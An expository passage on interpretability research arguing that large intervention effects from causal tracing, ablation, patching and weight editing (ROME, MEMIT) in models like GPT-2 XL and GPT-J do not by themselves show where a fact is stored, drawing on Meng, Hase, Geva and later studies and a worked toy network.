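# Why a large intervention effect does not show where a neural network stores information

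## Interventions on a network and the inference to a storage site

In interpretability research, the study of how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs, an intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a network. Researchers may switch the part off, replace its state with the one it had on another input, or change its weights. The resulting change in the network's answer is the intervention effect. Many researchers have used these effects to infer where a language model stores a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. If the model stops answering correctly when a part is switched off and answers correctly again when the part is restored, that part appears to store the fact.

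A large intervention effect shows only that the output depended on the part of the network that was intervened on, under the conditions of the experiment. Concluding that this part stores the fact requires further assumptions. These are easy to overlook because each is natural and all of them are true in the simplest possible network.

A *site* is any part of a network that one can intervene on, such as a layer at a given position in the text, an attention head, a neuron, or a set of weights. A *storage site* is a site whose learned weights supply information that the input does not contain.

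### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Weights are the numbers that a network learns in training and that stay fixed afterwards. GPT-2 XL, the OpenAI language model used in much of the early work, has about 1.5 billion of them. Activations are the numbers that the network computes anew for each input. A fact that persists across prompts must therefore be stored in the weights, and activations carry it only while the network is processing a prompt that requires it. Most of the interventions below change activations, so they don't directly test claims about storage, which are claims about weights.

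Current language models are mostly transformers. A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds two things:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + f_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^{(l)}$ is the output of that layer's attention, and $f_i^{(l)}$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron).

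Attention computes its output from the vectors at the current and earlier positions, so it can move information along the text. The MLP uses only the vector at the current position. It multiplies this vector by one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Each attention head and each MLP neuron adds its own term to the same stream (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Weight Patching*). After the last layer, the network converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

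In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is in, Seattle). The prompt expresses the subject and the relation, and the experimenter checks whether the network continues with the object. Researchers focus particularly on the last token of the subject. With one common tokenizer, which splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", that token is "le". Each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so "le" is the first position where the residual stream can reflect the whole name.

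### Ablation, patching, tracing and editing

Ablation replaces a site's activation with zero, with its average over many inputs, or with the value it takes on another input. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the average slightly more principled than zero because zero has no special meaning for an activation. In each case, the network continues its computation with the altered value, and the experimenter measures how the output changes.

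Activation patching copies a site's activation from one run of the network into another. Patching between the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds sites that respond to the landmark. Patching between one of these prompts and its Italian translation finds sites that respond to the language. A patching result always concerns the difference between two inputs, so the choice of inputs determines what the experiment tests.

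Patching can be done in two directions. One can damage a clean run by copying in an activation from a corrupted run, which is a run on an input that lacks the relevant information. If the right answer disappears, the clean activation was *necessary* for it. This direction is the same as the third kind of ablation. One can also restore a corrupted run by copying in a clean activation. If the right answer returns, that activation was *sufficient*, given everything else in the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions are not symmetric. Suppose the answer depends on a site C that activates only when it receives signals from both A and B. Damaging either A or B removes the right answer, but restoring A alone does not bring it back, because B is still corrupted.

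Causal tracing is a restoring patch with a particular kind of corruption. The experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, typically with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves, so that the network can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about. Then one site at a time gets its clean activation back. Let $P(o)$ be the probability of the right object, and call its value $p_1$ in the clean run, $p_0$ in the corrupted run, and $p_s$ in the corrupted run with site $s$ restored. The fractional effect of the site is

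$$E_s = \frac{p_s - p_0}{p_1 - p_0}$$

A site can be scored by the fraction of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs that restoring it closes, from 0 for no recovery to 1 for full recovery of the clean prediction. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used this score in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, and Park and Jo (2026) used it as a percentage in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, because the gap varies so much from model to model. In Hase and colleagues' trace of the Space Needle prompt, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 under noise, so a site that raised the probability to 0.462 when restored would score 0.5.

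All of these interventions leave the weights unchanged, and their effect ends with the run. A *weight edit* is a lasting change to the weights meant to change one answer, such as making the network output "Paris" as the Space Needle's location on every later prompt that asks for it. The best-known methods are ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which alters one matrix in one MLP layer, and MEMIT, which spreads many edits over several neighbouring layers.

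### A toy network with one store

A network small enough to work out by hand makes the logic easier to follow. It has one fact and two candidate answers, the right one and its best rival. The *answer margin* $m$ is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the rival. With only two candidates the softmax reduces to

$$P(o) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

Without the fact, the right answer has a margin of −3 over its rival and a probability of 0.047. One site, the store, detects the subject and adds 6 to the margin, which raises the margin to 3 and the probability to 0.953.

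Ablating the store to zero takes the margin from 3 back to −3. Corrupting the subject instead also gives a margin of −3, because the corrupted input does not activate the store, which therefore adds nothing. Copying the store's clean activation into this run restores the margin to 3, a fractional effect of exactly 1. Here, ablation and restoration both correctly identify the storage site.

Effects in probability and effects in margin do not match, though, as partial restorations show.

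| Amount the store adds | Margin | Probability of the right answer | Fraction restored, in probability | Fraction restored, in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.953 | 1 | 1 |

Each row adds the same 2 units, yet the middle step raises the probability by 46 percentage points and the outer steps by 22 each. Heimersheim and Nanda note that in a transformer, a boost of 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. They prefer the difference between two logits, because components add their outputs to the residual stream and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses the same kind of measure, comparing the true answer's logit with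 a false one's, on models in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative MLPs. Much of the earlier work, including the study that made causal tracing famous, reports probabilities instead.

### Tracing facts to the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) used 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completes with the correct object. Without noise, the correct object had an average probability of 27.0%. Adding noise to the subject, with ten random draws per prompt, lowered this to 8.47%. The average total effect, which is the gap that a restoration could close, was 18.6 percentage points.

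They then restored the residual stream at each position and layer, one at a time. Restoration had a large effect in two regions. One was the end of the prompt in the last layers, as expected, since the prediction is read from there. The other was the last subject token in the middle layers. Restoring the single vector at layer 15 there recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the gap, with the rest of the subject still corrupted by noise.

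To find out which part of the layer was responsible, Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored runs of ten neighbouring layers together. At the last subject token, the MLP effect peaked at 6.6 points and the attention effect at 1.6. They then restored the residual stream while keeping the MLPs at that position in their corrupted state. This removed the effect of restorations in the lowest layers but left most of the effect of restorations in higher layers. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern. The effect of restoring the early layers therefore seems to depend on the MLPs in the middle layers.

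From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers take in a vector that encodes the subject and output memorized properties of it. These outputs then accumulate in the residual stream, and attention in the higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. Under this proposal, a fact is located in the MLPs of a range of middle layers, as they process the last subject token. The traces concerned activations, but the project's web page presents the finding as one about MLP *parameters*.

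Meng and colleagues tested this proposal by editing the network. If the MLP at the site identified by tracing works as a memory, with the subject as the key and its properties as the value, it should be possible to write a new entry into it. Their method, ROME, does this with a small change to the MLP's second matrix. On 7,500 test facts in GPT-2 XL, the edited network gave the new, false object a higher probability than the true one in 100.0% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects that shared the original object, the true object still had the higher probability in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before any edit. When Meng and colleagues varied the layer and token position of the edit, the best results came at the last subject token in the middle layers. They took this agreement between tracing and editing as confirmation that the fact is stored there,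 but Hase and colleagues later found that tracing results for individual facts do not predict which layer is best to edit.

The height of the peak in the tracing result depends a good deal on how it is measured. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL but replaced the noise with a swap of subjects, "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". The MLP peak was two to five times higher under noise than under the swap. With noise, restoring five adjacent layers together gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of the five separate effects. Under the swap, with windows of five layers, the summed effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured in probability, but only 1.22 times when measured in logit difference. Zhang and Nanda do not call the original peak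 an illusion, and it would be hard to dismiss it as one.

The pattern is also an average, and Meng and colleagues show individual facts that don't fit it: for the maker of Windows Media Player, the decisive token is "Windows", the first word of the name. The pattern is fairly consistent across models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the early-to-middle MLP pattern in GPT and LLaMA models, but in Qwen-based models the early attention layers had the larger effect. Park and Jo, using a bigger Qwen model, found the MLP site dominant and early attention secondary. They also found the MLP site in diffusion language models, which fill in masked words in any order instead of left to right, though the peak was weaker and more spread out.

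### The inference in four premises

Suppose the tracing result is sound, and restoring a certain MLP site recovers the answer better than restoring any other site. To conclude that this site stores the fact, we also need a premise like the following.

1. The intervention effect shows what the site does in the undisturbed network.
2. A site on which the answer depends supplies the information, and does not merely pass it on or permit its use.
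3. The information is in one place, so effects rank sites by how much of it they hold.
4. If changing a site changes the answer, then what the site stored has changed.

The argument from tracing or ablation relies on the first three premises: that the site matters in ordinary operation, that it matters as a source, and that the site with the largest effect is the main source. In weight editing, researchers use the fourth premise to confirm the location that the other three have picked out. Few people would assert the premises so bluntly, but the step from "restoring this site recovers the answer" to "the fact is here" depends on them.

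Premise 1 is appealing because these experiments are so well controlled. A transformer run twice on the same prompt with the same settings gives the same scores, apart from rounding, so an experimenter who overwrites one activation has a nearly perfect control. Any other difference in the output comes from that one change. An older method trains a small classifier to read a property off the activations, but Meng and colleagues point out that the classifier can succeed even where the network does not use the property. An intervention at least shows that the output responds to the site. It is then easy to infer that the response measures what the site ordinarily does. This is true in the toy network, where ablation removes exactly the 6 units that the store contributes on a clean run.

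Two observations support premise 2. First, the prompt does not contain "Seattle", so some set of weights must connect the subject to it, and a site that brings "Seattle" back while the subject's tokens are full of noise is an obvious candidate. Second, attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions, so if the site of an effect only carried information, one might expect to find the effect in attention. Meng and colleagues found it mostly in the MLPs, which hold large weight matrices and which earlier research had already described as key-value memories.

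Premise 3 seems plausible because components add their outputs to a common stream, and the margin is roughly the sum of their contributions. A component that contributes 4 would then seem to hold more of the answer than one that contributes 2. Heat maps from causal tracing give the same impression, since they show a bright patch on a dark background. Choe and colleagues even compute a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality used in economics, over the layers' tracing effects, and where the effects are concentrated, they infer that the factual associations are too. Meng and colleagues take a looser position. They hold that information builds up over a range of middle layers and conjecture that any one of those layers could hold a given fact, but they still chose where to edit by looking for the peak tracing effect.

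As for premise 4, a successful edit looks more like a change of memory than any patch does. The edit lasts, changes only one matrix, carries over to rewordings of the question, and leaves most neighbouring facts as they were. One example on the project page edits GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Given a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin, which was not used in making the edit, the edited model continues as though the destination were Rome. In the toy network, it is entirely correct to read the edit as a change of memory. Rewriting the store to add 0 instead of 6 removes the fact, because the network held it nowhere else.

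## Where tracing finds a fact and where editing works

Meng and colleagues took the agreement between tracing and editing as confirmation, but they were comparing averages over many facts. Such averages can agree even when the two methods disagree on individual facts. Suppose editing works best at layer 6 for each of ten facts, while tracing peaks at layer 6 for six of them and at layer 18 for the other four. Both averages then peak at layer 6, even though tracing indicates the wrong layer to edit for four of the ten facts.

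Hase and colleagues checked, one fact at a time, whether the layers found by tracing matched the layers used for editing. They used GPT-J, a 28-layer model in which ROME and MEMIT edit layers between 4 and 9. They traced 652 facts, and many of the traces peaked outside that range, for instance at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If a trace shows where the model stores a fact, ROME was changing many facts by editing layers that did not store them.

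### Comparing the two, fact by fact

The facts came from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each prompt with its true object and with a false one for an edit to insert. Hase and colleagues took about a tenth of the dataset and kept only the prompts for which GPT-J produced the true object, because otherwise there would be no stored fact to locate. The test was lenient, since the object could appear anywhere in the first 36 tokens of the model's continuation. GPT-J passed on 32.6% of the prompts.

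For each fact and each layer, they restored the clean MLP outputs of five adjacent layers and recorded the largest fractional effect at any token position. Separately, they edited the fact with ROME at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21, 25 and 28, one layer at a time. They measured the success of each edit with a *rewrite score*:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

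Here $p_{\text{before}}$ and $p_{\text{after}}$ are the probabilities of the false object before and after the edit. The score is the share of the possible increase in probability that the edit achieved. If an edit raises the probability of "Paris" as the Space Needle's location from 0.02 to 0.51, the increase is 0.49 out of a possible 0.98, and the score is 0.5.

If tracing finds where a fact is stored, and that is the best place to edit it, then edits at a given layer should work better on facts with large tracing effects there. At layer 6, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on those facts. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

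Hase and colleagues then pooled the layers and measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores each variable explained. A regression on the choice of layer alone, which predicts the layer's average score for every fact, explained 94.7%. A regression on the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. A regression on both explained 94.8%, so adding the tracing effect to the choice of layer explained 0.1 percentage points more of the variance.

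### Making the edit more like the trace

One could object that inserting a falsehood is the wrong test, because knowing where a fact is stored ought to help with erasing it, even if it might not help with overwriting it. Hase and colleagues therefore compared five editing problems. Their example is the prompt "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in", whose true completion is Spain.

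- Error Injection, the standard problem, makes the model answer "Sweden".
- Tracing Reversal makes it give the answer it gave when noise corrupted the subject.
- Fact Erasure lowers the probability of "Spain".
- Fact Amplification raises the probability of "Spain", which is often well below 1 even when the model answers correctly.
- Fact Forcing makes the model answer "Spain" when the subject is full of noise.

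Fact Forcing has little practical use, but it closely copies the design of causal tracing. Both methods use the same noisy input and try to bring the probability of the same correct answer back up. The main difference is that tracing restores activations, while Fact Forcing changes weights.

They also added MEMIT, which spread its change over five layers so that the edited layers could match the five that a trace restores. Another added method, constrained fine-tuning, used gradient descent to adjust the weights of one layer or five, with a limit on how far any weight could move. The table shows how much of the variance in rewrite scores the regressions explained, first with the choice of layer alone and then with the tracing effect added.

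| Editing problem | ROME, layer alone | ROME, with tracing | Fine-tuning of five layers, layer alone | Fine-tuning of five layers, with tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection | 0.947 | 0.948 | 0.775 | 0.777 |
| Tracing Reversal | 0.294 | 0.310 | 0.751 | 0.752 |
| Fact Erasure | 0.857 | 0.858 | 0.698 | 0.700 |
| Fact Amplification | 0.880 | 0.880 | 0.424 | 0.436 |
| Fact Forcing | 0.422 | 0.425 | 0.634 | 0.666 |

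The largest gain for any problem and method is the 3.2 points for Fact Forcing with fine-tuning. In this case, facts with larger tracing effects were somewhat easier to force at many layers. Hase and colleagues attribute this relationship to the noisy input, since changing the target or switching between raising and lowering a probability made little difference in the other problems. Even so, always editing an early-to-middle layer works better for Fact Forcing than using the traces to choose a layer.

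Many of these gains, including the 0.1 points for ROME in Error Injection, are statistically significant, but they are too small to help anyone choose a layer. With more than 5,000 pairs of facts and layers, even a very weak relationship will reach significance.

### How much variance there was to explain

The headline figure of 94.7% is less impressive than it looks, because when nearly every edit succeeds, no variable can predict very well which ones will. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last.

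Most of the 94.7% of variance explained by layer choice comes from the difference between layer 28, where ROME fails, and the other layers. The layer-only regression's published root mean squared error of 0.073 and R² of 0.947 imply a standard deviation of about 0.32 across all scores. If every layer average but one is above 0.96, the remaining one must be close to zero to produce that much spread. ROME probably fails at layer 28 for a reason unrelated to storage. It writes at the last subject token, and no attention follows the last layer to carry the new value to the end of the prompt.

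The same ceiling makes the correlation of −0.13 hard to interpret. Almost all the edits worked, so the correlation reflects small differences between them, and its sign deserves little weight.

Most of this objection does not hold for the other methods and metrics. With MEMIT in Error Injection, the choice of layer explained 67.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and tracing explained only 0.1 points of the remaining 32.3%. The *paraphrase score* applies the same formula to reworded prompts, where edits succeed less uniformly. For ROME, the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of the variance in that score, and adding the tracing effect raised this to just 30.3%, leaving most of the variance unexplained.

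Tracing effects can help explain the variance in edit success even if edits work worse where those effects are larger. When Hase and colleagues averaged the rewrite and paraphrase scores with a third score, for leaving similar subjects alone, ROME's results had a somewhat negative relationship with tracing effects at most layers. The third score is weak evidence by itself, because layer and tracing together explained only 1.5% of its variance for ROME. That could be because they are useless predictors or because the score is noisy.

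The best layer to edit depends on the measure used. Editing an island's location can leave the model treating the island as a university campus. To measure such damage, Hase and colleagues had the unedited model write short descriptions of each subject, then checked how improbable they were under the edited model. On this fourth measure, later layers were generally better to edit, roughly the reverse of the pattern for the other scores.

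### Checks on the tracing side

Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they repeated the comparison on GPT-2 XL and on ZSRE, a dataset of questions instead of unfinished sentences. The conclusion also held when they doubled the tracing window to ten layers, and when they used the effect at the last subject token instead of the largest effect at any token. It held again with the unscaled measures that Meng and colleagues had used, which gave a correlation of −0.006 at layer 6.

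They also replaced tracing with ablation. They set the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens to zero, five layers at a time, and measured the fraction by which the right answer's probability fell. These effects did not predict edit success either, so the problem is not limited to tracing's use of noise and restoration.

Perhaps each fact is stored across so many layers that an edit at any layer changes part of it. To test this, Hase and colleagues selected the 74 facts with the most concentrated tracing effects, those where at most three layers besides the peak had an effect at least half as large as the peak's. For these facts, the choice of layer explained 92.7% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect as a predictor raised this to 92.9%.

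It is harder to dismiss the objection that the trace of a single fact may be a poor measurement. If the measured peak shifts for reasons unrelated to storage, it will fail to predict edit success even if storage matters a great deal. The peak does seem to shift in this way. Hase and colleagues found that its position depends on the size of the tracing window, because a wide window runs off the end of the network and favours layer 5 over layers 1 to 4.

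The layer that tracing identifies also depends on the prompt's wording. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KnowledgeDebugger*, traced the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". The first and last prompts open with the same words, and each position attends only to itself and earlier ones, so the clean activations over "The Eiffel Tower" are identical. The shift from 16 to 20 must therefore come from the rest of the prompt or from the random noise. Benz and colleagues give only a handful of examples, meant to illustrate a software tool, but the place where a fact is stored should not move by four layers because the sentence ends differently.

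If the traces are noisy, a better method of localization might be able to guide editing. Tracing itself would still be a poor guide, because an editor using it has only the noisy trace to go on.

### Newer models

The original experiments tested two models, with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, on short English prompts about a fixed set of relations. Hase and colleagues warn that larger models and other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. Later work on newer models mostly tests instead whether *averaged* traces point to the layers where editing works best on average.

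Early evidence suggested that tracing could show where to edit. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), which introduced MEMIT, compared edits to four sets of layers where tracing effects were high with edits to one set of late layers where they were low. The late edits performed considerably worse. But late edits also leave fewer attention layers to pass the new information along, so the result may not reflect where facts are stored.

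On newer models, averaged tracing results agree with editing success in some cases but not in others. Park and Jo moved a four-layer editing window through two diffusion language models and compared its success with the averaged trace. The rank correlation across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream, where editing still worked well far beyond the layers with large tracing effects. Two other localization methods, one based on gradients and one on ablation, agreed closely with tracing in both models, with correlations of at least 0.90, so the mismatch in Dream is not specific to tracing. This agreement does not show that the methods found where the facts are stored because, as *LACUNA* (2026) points out, testing one localization method against another measures only whether the two agree. Park and Jo ultimately chose their layers by trying them all. The best windows were layers 1 to 4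 in a LLaMA-3 model and 7 to 10 in a Qwen2.5 model.

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) comes closer to answering the fact-by-fact question. For GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B, the study found the best layer for each fact by exhaustive search and compared the results with using a single fixed layer for all facts. The fixed layer did almost as well. On CounterFact in GPT-2 XL, its rewrite accuracy was 98.7%, against 100% when the layer was chosen for each fact. The gap was wider on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text, at 82.6% against 89.0%. A layer chosen by averaged tracing reached only 68.9% there, though the layers this method picked still beat random ones. These results fit the earlier finding that the layer matters much more than the fact.

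Datta and colleagues also cite a follow-up that corroborates the original result on additional models, but it is Hase's own doctoral thesis. *LACUNA* cites a second group, Lee and colleagues (2025), for a similar finding about unlearning, the attempt to make a model forget. There is still little independent support for the fact-by-fact result on current models.

Researchers still choose layers by tracing. *Moir* (2026) picks the six adjacent layers with the largest summed tracing effect, layers 2 to 7 in Llama-3.1-8B. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses a related criterion to choose layers 3 to 10 in Gemma-2-2B, and also compares eight candidate bands by editing the same 1,000 facts in each. Both papers choose one band for the whole model, so the failure of tracing on individual facts is not direct evidence against their choices. However, because of that failure, they need editing results to justify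 the bands they choose.

### What the result refutes, and how its authors read it

The experiments refute the use of causal tracing to choose which MLP layer to edit for a given fact, but not its use to choose the token. ROME works better on average at the last subject token than at other tokens, as tracing suggested, and Park and Jo found the same pattern in diffusion models. Hase and colleagues did not test the token choice fact by fact, and they say such a test would be stronger evidence.

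The results also do not settle where GPT-J stores its facts. Tracing may have found the stores and editing then succeeded somewhere else, as Hase and colleagues often imply, but their data fit equally well if tracing never found the stores. They also did not test other kinds of localization. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), for example, distinguishes methods that trace effects on the output from methods that look for the MLP layers where a fact first enters the model's representation of the subject.

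Hase and colleagues offer two interpretations of the poor match between tracing and editing results. One is that tracing shows where activations carry the information during a run, while editing experiments show where changing the weights best alters the answer. There is no general reason to expect these places to coincide, so the mismatch need not discredit either method.

They also offer a possible explanation for why edits succeed at layers with little tracing effect. Information builds up over many layers, and they suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the others have contributed. They summarize the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model. One would therefore expect it to matter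 where a fact enters the residual stream.

Either way, the ceiling that weakened the correlation also undermines the use of editing to confirm tracing. ROME inserted the new answer almost every time at layers 1, 5, 6, 9, 13, 17, 21 and 25. If a successful rewrite confirmed that a layer had stored the old fact, these results would confirm that all eight layers had stored it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) addresses this problem for edits to a model's internal representations. It proposes judging a location by the effect of the *best possible* intervention there, since an arbitrary edit may do well or badly for reasons specific to that edit.

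## Storing information and carrying it

If ROME can rewrite an answer at eight different layers, then "this layer stores the fact" must mean more than "an edit at this layer works". The same question of meaning arises for Premise 2, which is that a site the answer depends on supplies the information rather than just passing it on or permitting its use. To test this premise, we need a definition of storage that does not count every such site as a store by definition.

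### Four definitions of storage

The experiments described so far suggest four definitions of what it takes for a site to store a fact.

- Decodability: an observer can read the fact off the site's activations.
- Dependence: altering the site changes the answer.
- Supply: the site's learned weights provide information that the input lacks.
- Editability: a change to the site can make the network give a different answer.

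In the toy network with a single store, all four definitions pick out the same site. They give different results in harder cases, such as the embedding of a subject's name.

Decoding a fact from a name's embeddings does not show that the embeddings store it. A classifier can learn to output "Seattle" from the embeddings of "Space Needle" by memorizing the pairing, in which case the classifier holds the fact and the embeddings only identify the name. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, avoided this problem by training nothing. They converted each embedding into token scores with the model's own output matrix, took the 50 highest-scoring tokens, and calculated the percentage that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. For the token in each name with the highest percentage,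 the average was 19.3% in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J. Some of a subject's attributes are therefore readable before any layer has run.

The embeddings of "Need" and "le" can't supply the Space Needle's location, because these tokens also occur in many other words. Yet by the dependence definition, the subject's embeddings store everything the network can output about it, since adding noise to them destroys the answer and restoring all of them undoes the corruption completely, for a fractional effect of exactly 1. The supply definition correctly implies that the embeddings of "Need" and "le" don't store the location. It still allows other embeddings to store facts, because an embedding is a row of learned weights, and the embedding of a name that forms a single token could supply a few facts about its bearer.

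A relay, which passes on information that another site supplied, is a second hard case. It satisfies every definition except supply, because an observer can read the fact off its activations, the answer depends on the relay, and changing the relay can alter the answer.

The third case is a fact that the network infers but never stored as such. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this for edited models. If an edit changes Watts Humphrey's university from Trinity College to Harvard, the model should also answer that he studied in Boston, not Dublin. Suppose the unedited network had combined one store for his college with another for the college's city. Ablating either store would remove the answer "Dublin", and editing either could change it, but neither holds the fact that Humphrey studied in Dublin. By the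 supply definition, each store provides one premise, and the conclusion exists only while the network is processing the question. In an evaluation the paper cites, edited models passed such tests about 50% of the time, compared with about 90% for simple rewordings. The failures are ambiguous because the model may have stored the city separately, or the edit may have changed little more than a sequence of words.

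Editability has a further weakness as evidence of storage, which *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* demonstrates for truthfulness. A standard heuristic intervention steered a model's answers far better at attention heads selected as the location of truthfulness than at 16 random heads. But when the experimenters searched for the best possible intervention at each set of heads, the random heads often did just as well. The experiment changed activations and tested a broad trait rather than a single fact, but it still shows that a suitable path to the output may be all a site needs for an intervention there to control the answer.

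The remaining definition of a storage site is supply, which this report has used from the start. It is the hardest to test because it requires finding out what the weights add to their input, whereas one ablation is enough to establish dependence.

### Sites that matter without storing anything

If we add a relay to the toy network, the store still adds 6 units when the prompt names the subject, but those units reach the output only through the relay. Ablating the store still lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.953 to 0.047. Ablating the relay also lowers it to 0.047, because it blocks the same 6 units further along. We therefore can't determine from these two results which site is the store.

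Other sites can affect the answer without storing the fact. An *address* specifies which fact to retrieve, for example by identifying the subject. A *gate* determines whether a signal gets through, perhaps only when the answer should be a location. A *read-out* turns an internal signal into scores for tokens. *General support* is whatever the network needs to produce any answer, such as keeping activations at a scale that later layers can use.

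Let $a$ be 1 when the address has identified the subject and 0 otherwise, and let $g$ be 1 when the gate is open and 0 when it is shut. The store outputs $6a$, the gate multiplies this by $g$, the relay copies the product to the end of the prompt, and the read-out adds it to the margin:

$$m = -3 + 6ag$$

We assume that if general support fails, all scores become equal, so the margin is 0. The table shows what happens when we ablate each site in a clean run and when we restore it in a run with noise on the subject.

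| Role of the site | Probability of the right answer after ablation | Fraction restored after subject noise |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 0.047 | 1 |
| Store | 0.047 | 1 |
| Gate | 0.047 | 0 |
| Relay | 0.047 | 1 |
| Read-out | 0.047 | 1 |
| General support | 0.5 | 0 |

Ablation gives the same result for five of the six roles. Restoration distinguishes the gate and the general support from the store, because noise on the subject doesn't change them and so there is nothing to restore. But it gives the address, the relay and the read-out the same perfect score as the store. Ablation can also make a store look less important than a relay, because ablating a relay fed by several stores does more damage than ablating any one of those stores.

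Freezing one site in its corrupted state while restoring another helps a little, because it reveals their order. Restoring the store while the relay is frozen recovers none of the original output, whereas restoring the relay while the store is frozen recovers all of it. The store must therefore come before the relay. But by the same test, the address comes before the store, so the order of the three sites does not reveal which one supplies the fact.

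Real networks also contain sites that contribute to the answer without depending on the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes "relation heads", attention heads that read mainly from the words expressing the relation. On a prompt asking for a city, such a head would raise the scores of many cities, whichever landmark the prompt names. The study found these heads by dividing each head's direct contribution to the output scores according to the tokens the head read from. For relation heads, the part from the relation's tokens was more than ten times as large as the part from the subject's. Patching the top few relation heads did not reduce performance on average, which indicates that they do not depend on the subject even indirectly. However, preliminary results suggest that their contributions depend on it more in larger models.

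A relation head supplies information missing from the input, since the network had to learn which words are cities, but it does not supply the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Whether its effect looks large depends on the measure. If a head raises "Seattle" and "Paris" equally at the expense of all other words, the probability of "Seattle" goes up while its margin over "Paris" stays the same.

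### What a restored activation carries

With causal tracing, it is particularly easy to confuse the information used to look up a fact with the stored fact itself. The noise changes only the subject's embeddings and leaves the network's weights unchanged, so if layer 20 stored the fact before, it still does. The network fails because the noise has removed the information about which subject to look up.

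Restoring an activation can repair this failure in two ways. The restored vector may already contain "Seattle", which later layers only need to pass on. Or it may contain only the subject's identity, which later layers use to look up the city as usual. Meng and colleagues do not intervene on later computation after restoring the state, so either kind of vector can bring the answer back. A similar ambiguity arises in research on amnesia, because a patient may fail to recall a memory that the brain has kept.

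Meng and colleagues narrowed the possibilities by freezing the MLPs, which showed that states restored in the lowest layers need further processing by the middle MLPs. That processing could have added "Seattle", as they proposed, or combined "Space", "Need" and "le" into a usable address for the tower. In the toy network, restoring the address has no effect if either the store or the relay is frozen.

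### Three steps in recalling a fact

Geva and colleagues studied in more detail how information travels from the subject to the answer. For each of GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, they used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that the model completed correctly. Their main method, attention knockout, prevents one position from attending to another across 9 neighbouring layers in GPT-2 XL and 5 in GPT-J. They contrast it with causal tracing and describe it as a test of where critical information *propagates*, not where it is located.

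The first step is subject enrichment, in which the residual stream at the last subject token comes to represent more and more words related to the subject. In layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, for example, the vector for "Iron Man" gives high scores to "Marvel", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark". By the upper layers, close to half of the 50 highest-scoring tokens come from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, a much higher share than in the embeddings. When Geva and colleagues zeroed the outputs of early MLPs at this position, ten layers at a time, the share at layer 40 fell by about 88%. Zeroing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%.

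Next, information about the relation moves to the end of the prompt. Blocking the last position's attention to the tokens outside the subject reduced the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking its attention to the subject's tokens reduced the probability by up to 60%, and this effect peaked in later layers. The order was the same for prompts that mention the relation before the subject.

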